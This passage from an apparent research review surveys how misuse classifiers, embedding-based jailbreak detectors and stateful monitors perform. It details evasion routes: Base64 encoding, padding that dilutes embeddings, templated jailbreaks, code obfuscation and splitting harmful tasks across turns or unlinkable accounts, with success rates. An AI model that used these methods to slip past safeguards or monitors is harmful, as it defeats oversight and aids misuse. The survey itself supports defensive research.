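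Wen and colleagues also tried having each model undo the disguise before translating. This made the results worse for six of the seven models. GPT-4.1 correctly translated about 70% of the programs that the disguise had caused it to fail, but it failed on 8.4% of the much larger group it had been getting right. Unlike decoding Base64, undoing code obfuscation with a language model introduces errors. A separate, stronger model might do this better, but Wen and colleagues did not test that.

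*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether chatbots could find traces of an attack in code, such as the address a program contacts. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok found nearly all of them after renaming, dead code and flattening, but almost none after encryption. Cohere's model began to fail on the simpler disguises. However, a program must decrypt an address before using it, so a monitor that watches the program run, like the one Amer and colleagues describe, could still detect the address.

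### Flawed code, malicious code and the choice of language

Most of these studies measure vulnerability detection, which is only a proxy for misuse classification. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, point out that work on "code security" routinely confuses vulnerability tests, which check whether code contains an accidental weakness, with refusal tests, which measure whether a model declines to write something malicious.

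Flaw-finding results could understate or overstate how well classifiers detect disguised malicious code. They might understate it because a flaw may be one missing check in 250 lines, whereas a malicious program's main function is usually harmful, which gives a classifier more places to notice the harm. They might overstate it because the tests leave out dual use. Whether a program has a flaw doesn't depend on who runs it, but whether dual-use code is malicious can.

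There is especially little direct evidence on switching programming languages, the code equivalent of translating a request into Welsh. A good test would ask for the same malicious program in several languages, add harmless requests in each, and compare recall and false positives, but such tests are scarce. *RMCBench* (2024), a set of 473 requests for malicious code, includes code in nine languages, among them Python, Java, Go and PHP. However, the headline results that Young and Moody collected from it and similar sets compare models and types of task, not programming languages.

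Tools that scan published software packages for malicious code have a more obvious gap in the languages they cover. *MalTotal* (2026) compared a new detector with eight existing ones on packages in five languages. All eight handled Python, JavaScript or both, but only two supported Go, Java and PHP, so the other six offer no protection against an attacker who writes in one of those three. Language models will give a verdict on code in any language, but it is an open question whether the verdicts are equally good in all of them.

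### Requests for programs and requests for knowledge

Young and Moody found thirteen public sets of 100 to 12,662 prompts for testing whether models refuse to produce malicious code. One of them, MalwareBench, measures the effect of disguising the request. Across 29 models, the average refusal rate fell from 60.9% on 320 plain requests to 39.9% after researchers applied eleven jailbreak methods to them.

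Whether a request comes as words or code also affects how often models refuse it, but the evidence conflicts on which they refuse more. In RMCBench, models refused 40.4% of requests that described the malicious program in words, but only 11.5% of those that supplied code to work on. In RedCode, a test of AI agents that run code, agents rejected risky instructions more often when they came as code than in words. The tasks differ, since RMCBench tests whether models will write malicious code, not run it.

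Refusal rates from different test sets are hard to compare partly because many sets mix requests for a working program with requests for an explanation, such as how a certain kind of malware operates. Young and Moody argue that these involve different dangers, because an attacker can use a working program immediately but has more work to do after getting an explanation. Blocking explanations also does more harm than blocking programs, since security depends on people discussing weaknesses openly.

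In an unpublished test by Young and Moody, thirteen models specialized for coding refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but complied much more often with requests for programs corresponding to that knowledge. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

A gap like that can make the same model look safer in one study than in another, depending on the share of code requests in each test set. Suppose a model refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 50% of code requests. Its overall refusal rate would be 86% on a set with 20% code requests, but 59% on a set with 80%.

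Young and Moody used five language models to sort existing prompts into requests for runnable malicious code and requests for security knowledge, accepting a label if at least three models agreed. Their first collection, in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), drew on four prompt sets and contains 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge. The second, in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), drew on eight sets and contains 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge.

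The labels look reliable. For the second collection, Young and Moody replaced four of the five judges with different models, and the new panel gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels had labeled. At least four of the five judges on the new panel agreed on 95% of all prompts. As in the Chinese translation test, a safety filter interfered. The service hosting one judge blocked 123 of the 6,675 prompts, but the other four judges' votes were enough to label them.

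Agreement about whether a prompt asks for code doesn't establish that the prompt is malicious. About a fifth of the prompts in the second collection, 1,377 in all, come from a set of innocent-looking developer requests that had led models to include links to scam websites in their code. The requests never state a harmful purpose, and a developer could send one in good faith. A request filter would arguably be right to let them through, and only a filter on the answer could catch the scam link. Measuring a request filter's recall on the whole collection would therefore count arguably correct decisions as misses.

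The collections also contain only prompts, with no results from models or filters and no matching set of harmless requests. A tester can use them to measure recall on malicious code requests, but not the false-positive rate. Measuring that rate would require ordinary programming requests and, above all, requests like those Campbell and colleagues collected, in which defenders ask for help in the same words that attackers use.

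## Experiments on embedding-based detectors

An embedding-based detector classifies a message by how close its vector is to the vectors of messages that people have already labelled, without inferring the sender's intent. This makes it fast, but it has particular trouble distinguishing defenders from attackers who use the same words.

### From a message to a decision

The detector first splits the message into tokens. A small neural network, called the encoder, then computes a vector for each token. Because the network processes the tokens together, each vector also reflects the surrounding words. In the usual design, the detector averages the n token vectors **h**₁ to **h**ₙ and divides the average by its own length:

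**e** = (**h**₁ + **h**₂ + … + **h**ₙ) / n

**x** = **e** / ‖**e‖**

The detector can then compare two messages by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which for vectors of length one is the dot product **x**·**c**. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Developers train encoders to give sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so "The bakery opens at nine" should lie close to "You can buy bread there from 9 a.m.", although they share few words.

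There are two common ways to reach a decision. One is to pass **x** to a small trained classifier, as Reflex-Guard does. The other is to keep a database C of vectors of known attacks and block the message if its closest match is close enough:

s(**x**) = max over **c** in C of **x**·**c**, and block if s(**x**) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that the operator can update such a database without retraining anything, by adding the vector of each new attack.

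Operators like these detectors mainly because they are fast and cheap to run. In Reflex-Guard, the encoder takes 35.3 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, and the fastest classifier adds 2.3. An encoder this small can also run on the operator's own machines, so a hospital or law firm doesn't have to send its users' messages to an outside moderation service.

### Reflex-Guard's results

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven small classifiers on the same 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The best one caught 95.9% of harmful test prompts. The 37.6 milliseconds they report is for a different classifier, which caught 95.8%, and it leaves out some overhead. The full pipeline with this faster classifier averaged 55 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 285 milliseconds. The 255-millisecond figure for Llama Guard 2 comes from earlier work, not from a test on the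 same hardware.

The researchers then tried three kinds of attack on the classifier with the best recall:

| Attack | Prompts | Caught at threshold 0.25 | Caught at threshold 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string added at the end | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64, decoded first | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64, not decoded | 100 | 7% | not reported |
| Request hidden in a harmless template | 60 | 0% | 100% |

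The effect of decoding is far too large to be sampling error. The perfect scores are less certain, because a detector that caught all 60 prompts could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold caught every template attack and caused no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, but their results conflict. They report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, yet nearly one flag in twenty was false at the much higher threshold of 0.25. They also report that most of the template attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which would put them below the lower threshold. Even if the results are right, the fix is sensitive to the exact threshold, because recall on the template attacks dropped to 75% at 0.04 and to zero at 0.07. The researchers chose the threshold by looking at the attack, which an operator facing a new attack can't do.

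The study gives almost no evidence about languages other than English. It uses an English encoder, and although the test set includes 800 Bengali prompts, expanded from 315 by paraphrasing, Ahmed and colleagues don't report recall on them separately. The Bengali prompts were all harmful and the harmless prompts were in English, so a classifier could have scored perfectly on the Bengali ones by flagging anything in that language.

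### Text the encoder cannot read

An encoder trained on English has no useful representation of Base64 text such as `VGhlIGJha2VyeSBvcGVucyBhdCBuaW5l`, so the text's vector tends to land among those of harmless text. Reflex-Guard gave harmful Base64 prompts an average probability of harm of 0.09 without decoding and 0.63 after decoding. The detector's output therefore doesn't show that it failed to interpret the prompt.

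Translation causes less trouble if the encoder is multilingual. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) built a database of 13,811 harmful English prompts and compared it with messages in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts they caught with their main encoder.

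| Test set | English | Three other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same collection as the database | 25.6 | 20.1–22.8 |
| A second set of templated attacks | 91.9 | 78.5–87.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 14.0–21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad mix of unsafe prompts | 3.3 | 4.5–6.4 |

Translation lowered detection by 4 to 13 percentage points on the second set. On the broad mix, the detector caught almost nothing in any language, so it did no worse in the other languages than in English. The kind of attack mattered much more than the language, at least for these four languages, all of which have plenty of training text.

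### Dilution

Averaging causes trouble even when the encoder understands every word. Suppose that a tenth of a message's token vectors point in a direction **a** that the detector associates with harm, and the other nine-tenths point in a perpendicular, harmless direction **b**. The average is 0.1**a** + 0.9**b**. Its length is √(0.01 + 0.81) ≈ 0.906, so its cosine with **a** is

0.1 / 0.906 ≈ 0.11.

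If the detector blocks at a cosine of 0.8, the message passes easily. More generally, if a share f of a message points towards **a**, the cosine is f / √(f² + (1 − f)²). This reaches 0.8 when f is 4/7, so more than half of the message has to be harmful before the detector blocks it.

The dilution account is a simplification. In real messages, token vectors reflect their context, harmful and harmless directions are seldom perpendicular, and a trained classifier can put a heavy weight on a faint signal. Reflex-Guard gave the prompts with nonsense strings an average probability of 0.79, so modest padding doesn't necessarily hide a request. The prompts in harmless templates averaged only 0.05, which fits the dilution account, although the templates also changed how the requests read.

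Jaiswal and colleagues found that long prompts full of reasoning consistently got past the light defences they tested. With a database of known attacks in place, about 25–30% of 74 elaborate attacks still worked on the larger models. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the rate may not carry over to a modern chatbot. The rate also depends on both the detector and the model, since the model can still refuse a prompt that the detector misses. Having a second model check the answers worked better on every model.

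### Attacks unlike the known ones

An embedding-based detector can catch a harmful prompt only if its database contains a similar one. This is probably why Alanova and colleagues got such different results on the templated attacks and the broad mix. Attackers copy and adapt popular templates, so new copies lie close to old ones. The broad mix covers many subjects in many styles, and most of its harmful prompts have no close neighbour in the database.

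Adding known attacks to the database can improve recall, but it can also raise the false-positive rate. The score is the similarity to the closest entry, so a new entry can raise a message's score but never lower it, and at a fixed threshold a larger database flags at least as many harmless messages. When Alanova and colleagues used all of their database instead of a quarter of it, at a looser threshold than the one in the table, recall on English prompts rose from 94.8% to 98.1% and the false-positive rate from 63.2% to 80.1%. They also report that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on that test set by 96%. The published counts imply that it let through only about 8 of 500 harmful prompts in some of those tests, so the threshold there was probably loose too.

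Ordinary tests also hide how much worse trained classifiers do on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in all. He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but fell to 0.912 when he held each dataset out of training and tested on it.

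Fomin's classifiers had partly learned to recognize where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so knowing the source often gave away the label, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin's classifiers used a chat model's internal activations rather than an encoder's vectors, but the weakness comes from the data. Reflex-Guard's data has the same structure, with all the harmless prompts coming from one collection. Several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

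### Topic and intent

An encoder built for search should place "How do I keep foxes out of the henhouse?" and "How do I let foxes into the henhouse?" close together, because a page that answers one is likely to be relevant to the other, but misuse detection requires them to be far apart.

The best measurement of this problem comes from other kinds of classifier. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Three of the detectors were their own: two fine-tuned language models and one based on word counts. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts that discussed security. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. The lowest rates at that F1 were between 23% and 28%.

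The researchers also added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had written in the same style, but the false alarm rate on prompts from public collections stayed far above 10%. Embedding-based detectors probably have the same problem, since they too learn from examples in which security vocabulary and attacks appear together, but the researchers didn't test them.

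Training the encoder on intent may improve detection more. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a small encoder trained to place requests with the same underlying aim close together. It led to higher recall on harmful tasks than much larger general-purpose encoders, whichever guard model made the final decision. The encoder only chose which requests the guard model should examine together, so the result supports using similarity to find suspicious material, but not to decide whether it is harmful.

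### Code in several programming languages

An operator could apply the same idea to code by comparing each program with a database of known malicious ones. This would catch a malicious program translated into another programming language only if the two versions had similar vectors, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. In *Bridging the Programming Language Gap* (2026), the vectors of code snippets still partly grouped by programming language until further training aligned them by task.

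Encoders differ widely in how well they match programs that solve the same problem in different languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, tested 14 encoders on 3,712 programming-contest problems, each with one solution in C++, one in Java and one in Python. For each program, they checked whether the ten programs in the other two languages that the encoder rated most similar included a solution to the same problem. The best encoder, CodeR, succeeded 99.6% of the time, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 50.0% and UniXcoder 12.6%. UniXcoder was built for code, while some general-purpose encoders scored 99%, so whether an encoder was built for code is a poor guide to its performance on this task.

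The encoders that did badly on this test were generally good at finding other programs by the same author. Their vectors evidently reflect style more than function, which makes them poorly suited to a detector that must handle disguised code.

Sun and colleagues also rewrote 100 short programs in each language without changing what the programs did, and measured how far the vectors moved. Rewriting loops and branches moved the vectors least, while adding code that never runs or dividing the program into functions differently moved them most. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and the most heavily edited versions.

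| Encoder | Loops and branches rewritten | Dead code added |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage-Code-3 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| CodeR | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| UniXcoder | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Dead code pads a program, and these figures are the most direct evidence here that padding changes an embedding. CodeR was the best at matching programs across languages, but heavy padding lowered its average cosine similarity below the toy example's threshold of 0.8, so resistance to one disguise evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

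These results are indirect evidence about misuse detection because the programs were harmless and short, and because ranking among the ten nearest neighbours is easier than meeting a fixed threshold that gives few false alarms.

### Using a large model's internal layers

The best response to these problems is to replace the small encoder with the model that will answer the request. A large chat model has learned many languages, and in some of its middle layers a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) find the layer where this similarity is strongest and train a small classifier, called an activation probe, on its activations.

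To choose the layer, they take N English sentences e₁ to e_N and their translations l₁ to l_N, and compute for each layer

U = average of cos(E(eᵢ), E(lᵢ)) − average of cos(E(eᵢ), E(lⱼ)) over all i ≠ j,

where E is the layer's activation vector, averaged over the tokens. The first term is high if translations lie close together. The second removes the credit a layer would get for placing *all* sentences close together. If translated pairs had an average cosine of 0.9 and unrelated pairs 0.3, the layer would score 0.6, but if unrelated pairs also averaged 0.9, it would score zero.

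In Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, a classifier on layer 57 averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% on layer 10 and 59.1% on the last layer.

Verma and colleagues trained the OMNIGuard classifier on 2,800 English examples and their translations into about half of 73 "languages", 53 of them natural languages and 20 ciphers such as Base64. Its accuracy averaged 86.2% on the natural languages and 73.1% on the ciphers. On languages missing from its training, it reached 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for PolyGuard. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard model, and it had further training on the same languages as OMNIGuard before the comparison.

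Much of OMNIGuard's lead comes from test sets that contain essentially only harmful prompts. On the sets that also contained harmless text, PolyGuard was slightly ahead, for example 78.3% to 76.7% on one and 76.1% to 73.1% on another. OMNIGuard is therefore about as good as a strong multilingual guard model. Its advantage, like that of other activation probes, is speed. It classified one set of harmful prompts in 0.04 seconds, not counting the answering model's own computation, while the fastest guard model took 4.85 seconds.

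Ciphers remain a weakness. Their layer scores were much lower than those for natural languages, so even this model represents enciphered sentences poorly. Requests wrapped in code were even harder to detect. When Verma and colleagues placed requests inside Python lists, stacks and strings, a version of OMNIGuard trained only on English classified them correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Fewer than five examples of each disguise raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The activations evidently contained the information needed to classify the requests, but the classifier had lacked examples to learn from.

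OMNIGuard also averages over tokens, so long padding could dilute its signal in the same way. Fomin's tests of this kind of classifier suggest that OMNIGuard would do worse on new sources of prompts than on familiar ones. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), a classifier on a model's last layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.98 despite adversarial framing, but the training and test prompts came from one collection, so it may also do worse on new sources.

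### What decoding, windowing and escalation repair

Decoding before classification works when the encoding is standard, reversible and easy to recognize. Reflex-Guard's preprocessor decodes Base64 but no other cipher, and no list of decoders can include a code that the user invents in the message itself. Ahmed and colleagues' published rule matches any four consecutive characters that are valid in Base64, so it would match the word "nine". A working system needs a stricter test to avoid turning ordinary English into gibberish.

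Windowing can reduce dilution. The detector cuts the message into overlapping pieces, scores each one, and acts on the highest score. In the toy example, if the harmful tenth is all in one place, a window of the same length placed exactly over it would have a cosine of 1, and a window twice as long would still reach 0.71. But each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window and 20 independent windows, about 2% of harmless messages would trigger one. Windowing also fails if the user scatters the request so that no window contains much of it, and it does not help the detector tell topic from intent. None of these studies tested windowing.

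Escalating to a stronger model is the most general of the three repairs, and the only one that helps separate topic from intent, because a large model can consider what the person is asking for. It depends on the detector escalating the right messages. Ahmed and colleagues suggest escalating cases that score close to the threshold. That would miss the undecoded Base64 prompts, which average 0.09, well below 0.25, so the operator would also need to escalate anything the encoder probably can't read, whatever its score.

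*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a cascade that avoids this difficulty. It flags prompts that closely match known jailbreaks and sends all others on for further analysis, so a prompt is never cleared just because it doesn't match the database. However, nearly all ordinary traffic then goes through the slower stage, which removes most of the speed advantage of embeddings.

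## Experiments on tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Splitting a task works partly because innocent people make the same requests. In the surprise-party example, other people ask for a cake recipe for thirty, a message about keeping Saturday free or the price of a village hall because they are baking for a school fair or organizing a wedding. If a service refused to plan surprise parties, a better classifier of single requests wouldn't help, because it could stop the party only by refusing everyone who made any one of these requests.

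A monitor's options depend on how the user spreads the parts. If they are all in one message, the problem is obfuscation. If they are spread over several turns of one conversation, the service has them all but must judge them together. If they come from separate accounts, the service must first work out which requests belong together.

*Magnet* (2026) gave tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools to act on a computer, in one turn, over several turns, or in parts that each went to a new agent. Agents refused least often when each part went to a new agent. The effect varied a lot between models, and splitting barely reduced refusals in some of them.

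### Building tests that require splitting

An attacker has a reason to split a task only if a strong model refuses the whole task and a weak model without safeguards can't do it alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* that existing test sets failed one of these conditions. A small open model solved more than 90% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security.

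The Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses pipeline starts from WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 rewrote to be more dangerous. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models without safety training agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions met all three conditions.

The researchers then tested whether Llama Guard 3 could tell prompts derived from these questions from prompts derived from ordinary WMDP questions. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split questions, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Further training on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was harder than ordinary traffic would be, because the harmless prompts also dealt with hazardous biology. It was also small, with only 50 source questions.

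Splitting helps the attacker because it avoids refusals, but it can make answers less accurate. On WMDP questions, which the strong model answers directly, splitting a question gave less accurate answers than asking it whole.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark for agents with 253 tasks designed to be split into parts. The researchers listed 335 elementary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, none of which implies harm. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph showing how the steps depend on one another. Software filled the steps with actions, one language model discarded implausible combinations, and another described each remaining task in ordinary words. The researchers checked all the tasks themselves. GPT-4o then split them into 1,522 parts, an average of six per task.

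To check that the parts looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues gave each one to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring parts. The guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. A human annotator who checked 150 parts agreed with each guard model on 95–99% of them, so the labels were mostly correct. If flags were independent, a 3% flag rate would lead a guard model to flag at least one part in about 17% of tasks split into six parts.

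The table shows, in percent, how often seven agents refused the tasks and how often they completed them in full. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any part.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
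| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Safety training did little to stop the split tasks. Mistakes, rather than refusals, caused 68–97% of the agents' failures on them. A weak Llama model with its refusals removed attempted every unsplit task but completed none, so an attacker would have needed a stronger model.

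These figures measure the agents' own refusals, with no separate classifier screening requests. All the tasks are in English, and nearly half concern audit tampering or financial crime. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts but left the agent's files and databases in place. A provider that hosted those files and databases might use them to connect the parts, but DecompBench did not test this.

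### Monitoring one user or one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor keeps a record for each user. Brown and colleagues tested one in 2025 that scores every prompt for harm and stores the user's highest-scoring prompts in a buffer. When a new request arrives, a language model reads it together with the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

This raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard 3 only from 0.76 to 0.79. Connecting the parts evidently takes a capable model. An attacker can also hide the parts among harmless requests. Doing so sharply lowered the share of flags that were correct in tests of single prompts, and it raised false alarms even for the monitors with a buffer. The design works only if the provider can trace all of a user's requests to that user.

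Recall doesn't show whether a monitor flags a user at a sensible moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore defined a harm window. It opens at the agent's first message that commits it to anything harmful, E, and closes at the action that carries out the overall goal, O. If the monitor's first flag comes at message t, it earns credit only if

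E ≤ t ≤ O.

Suppose in the party example the assistant gives the cake recipe at message 4, at message 9 agrees to write an invitation that says "don't tell Anna", and at message 16 books the hall. A flag at message 4 is too early, because the conversation could still be about a school fair. A flag at message 12 counts, because it comes after the invitation and before the booking. A flag at message 18 is too late.

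The benchmark includes 582 harmful tasks, each of which a user splits over one conversation, and 583 harmless conversations for comparison. The table shows results, in percent, for four monitors, all running on the open model Gemma 4. Each result uses the threshold that performed best while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall | First flag in window |
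|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78 | 33 |
| The whole conversation | Whether the requests add up to harm | 96 | 17 |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94 | 43 |
| Passages quoted from the conversation | The quoted passages | 93 | 50 |

Monitors that caught nearly every harmful task mostly flagged it at the wrong time, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. An early flag could be useful as a quiet warning to a human reviewer, but using it to cut off a conversation on thin evidence would often interrupt innocent users. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found something harmful before all but one. Counting flags up to four messages before the correct window as well-timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14–27 percentage points.

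The monitor in the first row reads one message at a time and still caught 78% of the split tasks, which seems to contradict the DecompBench results. The difference probably comes from the data, because in many of these conversations the agent does something plainly harmful well before the last part, whereas nearly all the parts in DecompBench look harmless. The monitor also reads the agent's actions, not just the user's requests.

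The timing figures are approximate. Language models set the start of each window, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of 40 cases. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered Gemma's share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. A false-positive rate of 10% is a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic aimed for.

### Finding one campaign across many accounts

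An attacker can evade a per-user record by opening more accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test defences and showed that it lets a weaker model draw on a stronger one. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

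Their defence looks for resemblances between accounts. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. A language model scores the request and its context for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the same text into a vector **e**.
3. The monitor computes the dot product **e**·**c** with the centre **c** of every existing cluster of similar transcripts. The request joins the closest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
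4. The cluster stores its most suspicious transcripts, without duplicates.
5. If the new request looks fairly suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious transcripts from other sessions, a language model reads the evidence together and allows or refuses the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less computing than comparing it with every earlier transcript. Only the last step is slow, and the monitor rarely runs it, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay.

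Brown and colleagues hid attacks in simulated traffic, most of it from coding agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and measured the false-positive rate as the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
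| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner. At a looser setting in the 100-to-1 traffic, it caught 85% of campaigns, and in the slowest cases it took about 25 harmful steps to do so. A standard monitor caught 68% and took 37 steps in its slowest cases.

The monitor improves detection but still misses a lot of misuse. Its false-alarm rate of 1.47% is about fifteen times Anthropic's target and would interrupt about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in the 100-to-1 traffic. Harmful campaigns are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred in real traffic, and the monitor's recall fell as the share of harmless traffic rose.

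Six people with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one campaign over several clusters and delay the review, and that ambiguous transcripts stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts can still hide some of the evidence.

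Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assumed that the provider receives one anonymous stream of requests and knows nothing about its users. (A different Sun led the group that tested encoders on programming contests.) They trained an encoder to place the parts of one harmful task close together, even when the parts have little in common on the surface, using the complete task as an anchor. When a request arrives, a second, unmodified encoder first checks whether it repeats an earlier one. If it does, the earlier decision stands. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if the trained encoder places it close enough to an earlier one.

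TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 77% of harmful tasks, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first part always gets through, because the system has nothing to compare it with. On average the first block came at part 2.65, so attackers usually had one or two answers by then. Simulated attackers who adapted to the system succeeded 18% of the time.

### When harmless users ask for the same things

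Both systems did well partly because their harmless traffic seldom resembled the attacks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published four months after TwinGate by its lead author and another group, examines what happens when harmless traffic does resemble them. It first distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A visible group contains the requests that the service can link to one another, for instance through an account. A coalition contains the requests whose answers end up with the same person. If someone uses five unlinkable accounts, their requests form five visible groups but one coalition.

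If three accounts each ask for one part of a task, the service's records look the same whether one person collects all the answers or three strangers each get one. A monitor that uses only those records must treat both cases the same way. Analyzing the requests more closely or filtering the answers doesn't help, because the text doesn't show where the answers go.

The theorem assumes the service has every other advantage, including unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which part each request supplies. The attacker gets one attempt at each part. Suppose that 50 harmless people ask for a large cake recipe, 30 for a message about Saturday and 10 for the price of a hall. One person planning a surprise party asks for all three, each time from a new account, and the service cannot tell that person from the others. It needs to withhold only one part to stop the planner, so it can turn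 away the fewest harmless people by refusing everyone who asks about halls, which affects 10 of them. If it is willing to turn away only two on average, it can refuse hall requests a fifth of the time, and the planner succeeds the other four-fifths.

In general, if B is the expected number of harmless requests that the service blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

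max(0, 1 − B/D).

This result depends on which accounts send the harmless requests. If all ten questions about halls came instead from one events company that had used the same account for years, the service could refuse hall prices to any account asking for the first time. The company would be refused only once, and the planner, who always uses new accounts, would never get the price.

Sun and colleagues calculated how many harmless requests a system would have to refuse to stop every attack, using 91 programming tasks that could serve cyberattacks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. If the harmless requests for each function come from one recognizable group, the system refuses one per task, or 91 in all (0.80%). If every harmless user arrives with a new identity, as the attacker does, it refuses 1,998 (17.54%).

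Even in the favourable case, the defence loses its advantage if the attacker can try again. Harmless users also retry after a refusal, so a service that blocks every attempt at a part uses up its limit on blocking harmless requests. If that limit is 1%, the best possible defence in this case allows 37% of attacks to succeed with two attempts per part and 92% with sixteen. The attacker can also use each refusal to work out which kinds of request get through, but the service never finds out whether it was right to refuse.

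The experiments tested actual defences on the same material. To build the test set, the researchers started from 500 synthetic tasks and kept those that commercial models refused when given the whole task, that a local model without safeguards couldn't complete alone, and whose parts worked when combined. Every part also needed at least ten matching harmless requests, each producing code that passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's version. The table gives the results for one attempt per part, on the families of tasks set aside for evaluation. A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

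| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge with descriptions of the forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
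| Judge with a record of functions supplied | 100% | 0% |
| Record built by matching requests to known functions | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Record with perfect knowledge of functions | 0% | 22.3% |

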